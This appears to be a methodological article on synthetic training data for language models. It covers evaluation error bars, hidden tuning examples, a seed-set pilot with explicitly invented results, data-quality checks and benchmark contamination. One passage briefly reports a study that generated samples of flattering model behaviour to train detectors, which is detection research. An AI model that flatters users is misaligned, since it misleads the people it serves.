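
Using several small generators did less damage than using one, but using several large generators did more. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models each refuse in consistent but different ways, so mixing them gives the student conflicting examples. They did not test this explanation. On plainly worded harmful requests, the 8B student trained on human answers gave seriously harmful responses 47% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for the versions trained on synthetic answers. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if every training example is harmless.

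## How can one tell whether a seed set is large enough?

A seed set is large enough when adding more real examples would no longer improve the student model by a worthwhile amount. Checking this means measuring differences of a few points, which usually takes more real examples than the seed set contains. For example, three seeds can be enough to start generating synthetic data, but judging the resulting student takes more than three test questions.

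### How precise is a test score?

Suppose a student has probability p of answering a randomly drawn test question correctly. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A single score s has mean p, and because s² equals s, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this figure beside every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. When two students take separate tests, their variances add, which makes the standard error of the difference about 1.4 times as large. These are the figures in percentage points for accuracies near 50%:

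| Test examples | Standard error | 95% margin, one score | 95% margin, difference of two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | ±13.9 | ±19.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | ±13.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 |

The errors shrink somewhat at higher accuracies. At 90%, 100 examples give a standard error of 3 points.

Some published gains look weaker once sampling error is considered. Zhu and colleagues report an 18.4% relative improvement for BARE on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The score rose from 49% to 58% on 100 test questions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 23 points. Their gain on medical questions, from 73% to 79%, also comes from 100 questions and has an interval from −6 to 18 points. Their best GSM8K result is much firmer, a rise from 17.8% to 35.8% on 500 questions, with an interval from about 13 to 23 points.

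These intervals are too wide if both students answered the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. A paired comparison makes use of this. Let b be the share of questions that only the new student gets right, and c the share that only the old one gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

The nine-point gain on HotpotQA could have come from 12 questions gained and 3 lost. The standard error would then be 3.8 points, and the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance. But it could also have come from 25 gained and 16 lost, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points and makes chance a reasonable explanation. The paper gives only the totals, so a reader can't tell which happened.

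Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. By this rule of thumb, a nine-point difference on 100 questions is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Models that write out their reasoning can also answer each question several times, and averaging these attempts removes some of the noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Averaging doesn't remove the noise that comes from the choice of questions, and it doesn't help with a classifier that always gives the same label to the same input.

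Related test examples carry less information than independent ones. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Five hundred emails from 50 customers could have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles these calculations. The calculations don't cover the variation between seed draws and training runs, which takes repeated runs to measure.

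### Real examples that nobody counts

A paper may report that a method needs only a handful of examples even though its designers used hundreds more to choose the prompt, the learning rate or when to stop training. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this "tuned" few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, and reserve "true" for methods whose designers make every choice using only the few examples.

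One study used five examples per task to choose prompts for nine models, up to the largest GPT-3. One of its selection methods was cross-validation, which holds out each example in turn and tests the prompt on it. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best available ones. For most model sizes, they beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time, and using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement.

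Training settings were no easier to choose. Perez and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method with 32 examples per task and 16 combinations of settings. Settings chosen by cross-validation scored 73.0 on average, compared with 73.9 for random settings and 77.2 for the best ones. The best prompts and settings may look better than they are, because the researchers picked them by their scores on the evaluation examples. The models are also old, and current ones are probably less sensitive to prompt wording. But five or even 40 examples still can't distinguish options that differ by a few points.

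The practice was already common in work on languages with little data. *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that validation examples sometimes outnumbered training examples. Choosing when to stop training without a validation set in the target language changed accuracy by up to 18 points, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

Later studies differ on how much tuning a few examples can support. In *Leveraging QA Datasets to Improve Generative Data Augmentation* (2022), adding a validation set of eight examples per label to a synthetic-data pipeline seldom produced a significant improvement. In image recognition, cross-validation on as few as four images was more successful in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023), where the loss compared with using a large validation set was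 mostly within 10%.

Validation examples could also be used for training. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examined methods that train on cheap, noisy labels and use clean examples only for validation. On most classification tasks, training on the clean examples worked better once there were ten. For labelling names in text, it took several hundred clean examples to do better.

The same objection applies to BARE's three seeds. Zhu and colleagues ran a separate learning-rate search for each generative task and don't say which examples they used to score the candidate rates. Every search gave the same rate, so the searches probably had little effect on the results, but a developer with only three examples could not have run them.

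Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced a decision. For a synthetic-data pipeline, this includes examples used to revise the generator's prompt, set a filter's threshold or pick a checkpoint. A developer who has no examples to spare for these decisions should make them in advance or tune them on a similar task with plenty of data.

### A pilot with nested seed sets

A pilot can show whether more seeds or more generated data would help. Suppose a company has 600 labelled support emails.

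1. Set aside 500 at random as the test set before writing any prompts. Emails from the same conversation must stay on the same side of the split.
2. Put the other 100 in random order. The first 10, the first 30 and all 100 are the seed sets, so each larger set contains the smaller ones.
3. Generate 10,000 examples from each seed set with the same generator and prompt, and take random subsets of 1,000 and 3,000.
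4. Train a student on each of the nine datasets for the same number of steps, and test all of them on the same 500 emails.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with two more random orders and average the scores.

Nesting makes it easier to attribute a gain to the added seeds, because the larger set isn't a separate draw that could be better by chance. However, the three repeats with 100 seeds all use the same seed emails, so they vary only in generation and training and understate the uncertainty. At a cent per example, the 90,000 generated emails would cost about $900, or $270 without the largest volume.

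Here is an invented set of results:

| Seeds | 1,000 generated | 3,000 generated | 10,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| 30 | 66% | 70% | 71% |
| 100 | 69% | 75% | 78% |

The company now has 100 seeds and 10,000 generated examples. At this volume, the last increase in seeds, from 30 to 100, added 7 points. The last increase in volume, from 3,000 to 10,000, added 3. Each step slightly more than tripled the quantity, so the gains can be compared directly, and adding seeds looks more useful than generating more examples. A company that had stopped at 1,000 generated examples would conclude the opposite, because there the extra seeds added 3 points and tripling the volume added 6.

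Both slopes end at the same student, so we can compare them by comparing the other two students. The one with 100 seeds and 3,000 generated examples scored 75%, and the one with 30 seeds and 10,000 generated examples scored 71%. By Wang's rule, the standard error of this difference is about 2 points, so the 4-point lead is just about enough to act on, though it would not have been with a test set of 100.

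The next tripling would take 200 more real emails or 20,000 more generated ones. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated for chat data, the real emails would cost about $260 and the generated ones about $200. If the slopes roughly continue, the real emails are the better purchase. The scaling formulas could replace this simple extrapolation, but nine noisy scores are too few to fit them reliably.

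If neither slope is clearly above zero, the seed set may be large enough, or something else may be limiting the student. Regenerating one dataset with a stronger generator helps distinguish these cases. Guo and colleagues recommend testing changes of generator or seeds separately from drawing more data from the same source.

Choosing the highest of nine scores biases the result upward. If all nine students were equally good, the winner's score would be about 2 points too high on average in this example. The company can get an unbiased final score by testing the chosen student on emails that arrive after the pilot.

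A developer with only 60 real examples can cross-validate the whole pipeline by generating synthetic data from 48, testing the resulting model on the other 12, and rotating until every example has been used for testing. Each rotation needs newly generated data, because otherwise the test examples would have shaped the training data. The standard error would still be about 6 points, so this method can detect only large effects.

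### Checks that need no training run

Training 27 students takes a lot of work, so developers often inspect the generated data instead. They count near-duplicates, measure how spread out the embeddings are, or test whether a judge can tell real examples from synthetic ones. How well do these checks predict the student's score?

*SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) reports the broadest test, which compared several checks with the scores of student models trained on different synthetic datasets. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means a check ranked the datasets in the same order as the models' scores and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to them.

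| Check | Sentiment of financial tweets | Database queries | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of embeddings | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.11 |
| Classifier separating real from synthetic | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| MAUVE (similarity of two text distributions) | 0.53 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Language-model judge with a written rubric | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

A check with a rank correlation of 0.5 identifies the better of two datasets roughly two times in three. That is enough to help discard poor datasets, but too unreliable to determine whether 100 seeds are better than 50. On database queries, training on the three datasets that a check ranked highest gave an average accuracy of 41% to 44%, depending on the check, compared with 38% across all datasets. On web navigation, no check produced a gain of even one point.

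All of these checks except the spread of embeddings also need real data, though it can be unlabeled. The correlation for the classifier was only 0.16 with 25 real queries and 0.59 with 50.

In some of Zhu and colleagues' results, differences between synthetic datasets clearly failed to predict differences in student scores. GPT-4o could pick out the base model's medical questions far more often than the instruction-tuned model's, yet students trained on either set scored 73%. When the task was to sort posts into 20 newsgroups, the base model's data covered 19 groups and the instruction-tuned model's covered 14, but the students scored 29% and 30%. Wide coverage evidently helped little while the examples were poor, since editing the base model's posts raised the score to 49%.

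*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) supports combining several measures. It compared 112 ways of generating examples of bad model behaviour, such as flattery, to train detectors. Methods whose outputs showed the intended behaviour more often tended to produce worse detectors. When the score also included coherence and diversity, its correlations with detector quality were consistently positive, but none exceeded 0.49.

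The strongest correlation comes from the GSM8K experiment in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, where diversity tracked accuracy almost perfectly across seven seed sizes, while fidelity showed no significant correlation with accuracy. Both metrics compare a generated dataset with a reference set. Fidelity is high if every generated example lies close to some reference example, and diversity is high if the generated examples are also spread over the whole reference set. Variants of a single problem could therefore have high fidelity but very low diversity. However, the researchers built the reference set from all of the roughly 7,500 training problems, which a developer with only 100 seeds could not do.

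Simple checks can still catch faults well. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023) found that even comparing the distribution of text lengths had strong predictive power. A rising share of near-duplicates as generation continues is a warning sign that the prompt or the seeds can produce little more new text. Reading 50 examples will often reveal more about the cause than average embedding distance, which *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes as too coarse to show how to improve diversity.

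### Leakage from the test set

A seed set can seem large enough because test material has leaked into the training data. Test examples may resemble the seeds, the generator may produce something close to a test question, or the generator may have been trained on the whole benchmark.

Researchers usually check synthetic data for overlap with test items by looking for shared runs of words. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports that its synthetic questions share almost no runs of 8 or 13 words with two benchmarks. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), at most 0.057% of rewritten web documents shared a ten-word run with a test item. In the LLM2LLM experiments, Lee and colleagues found that generated examples shared at most 66% of their words with a test item on three of five tasks, but up to 80% on the other two.

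Such checks catch copying but miss paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

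They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were rewritten versions of questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data, though for one model, part of this gap arose because training on clean data had lowered its accuracy. Outright copying had a similar effect in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), where a training set that included three copies of six benchmarks raised the average score on those benchmarks by 10.8 points.

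How to interpret this depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to sort its own emails benefits if training on some of them helps with others of the same kind. Its test results would be misleading only if the training data contained duplicates of the test emails. But a gain confined to one benchmark is poor evidence that a pipeline improves reasoning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues advise also reporting results on a related control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

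For a private test set, a practical check is to use embeddings to find the generated examples closest to each test item, then read the closest pairs. In the Olmo data, 60% to 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, so a high similarity score isn't enough to identify a duplicate.

A generator that was trained on the benchmark is harder to deal with. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found benchmark questions in CodeAlpaca, a dataset written by a GPT model. Such leakage makes small seed sets especially look better than they are, so a result like "three seeds are enough for GSM8K" may not hold on data that was never public. *ConStat* (2024) looks for contamination by testing models on the original benchmark and on rephrased and newly generated versions of it, but test examples written after the generator's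 training ended are safer.
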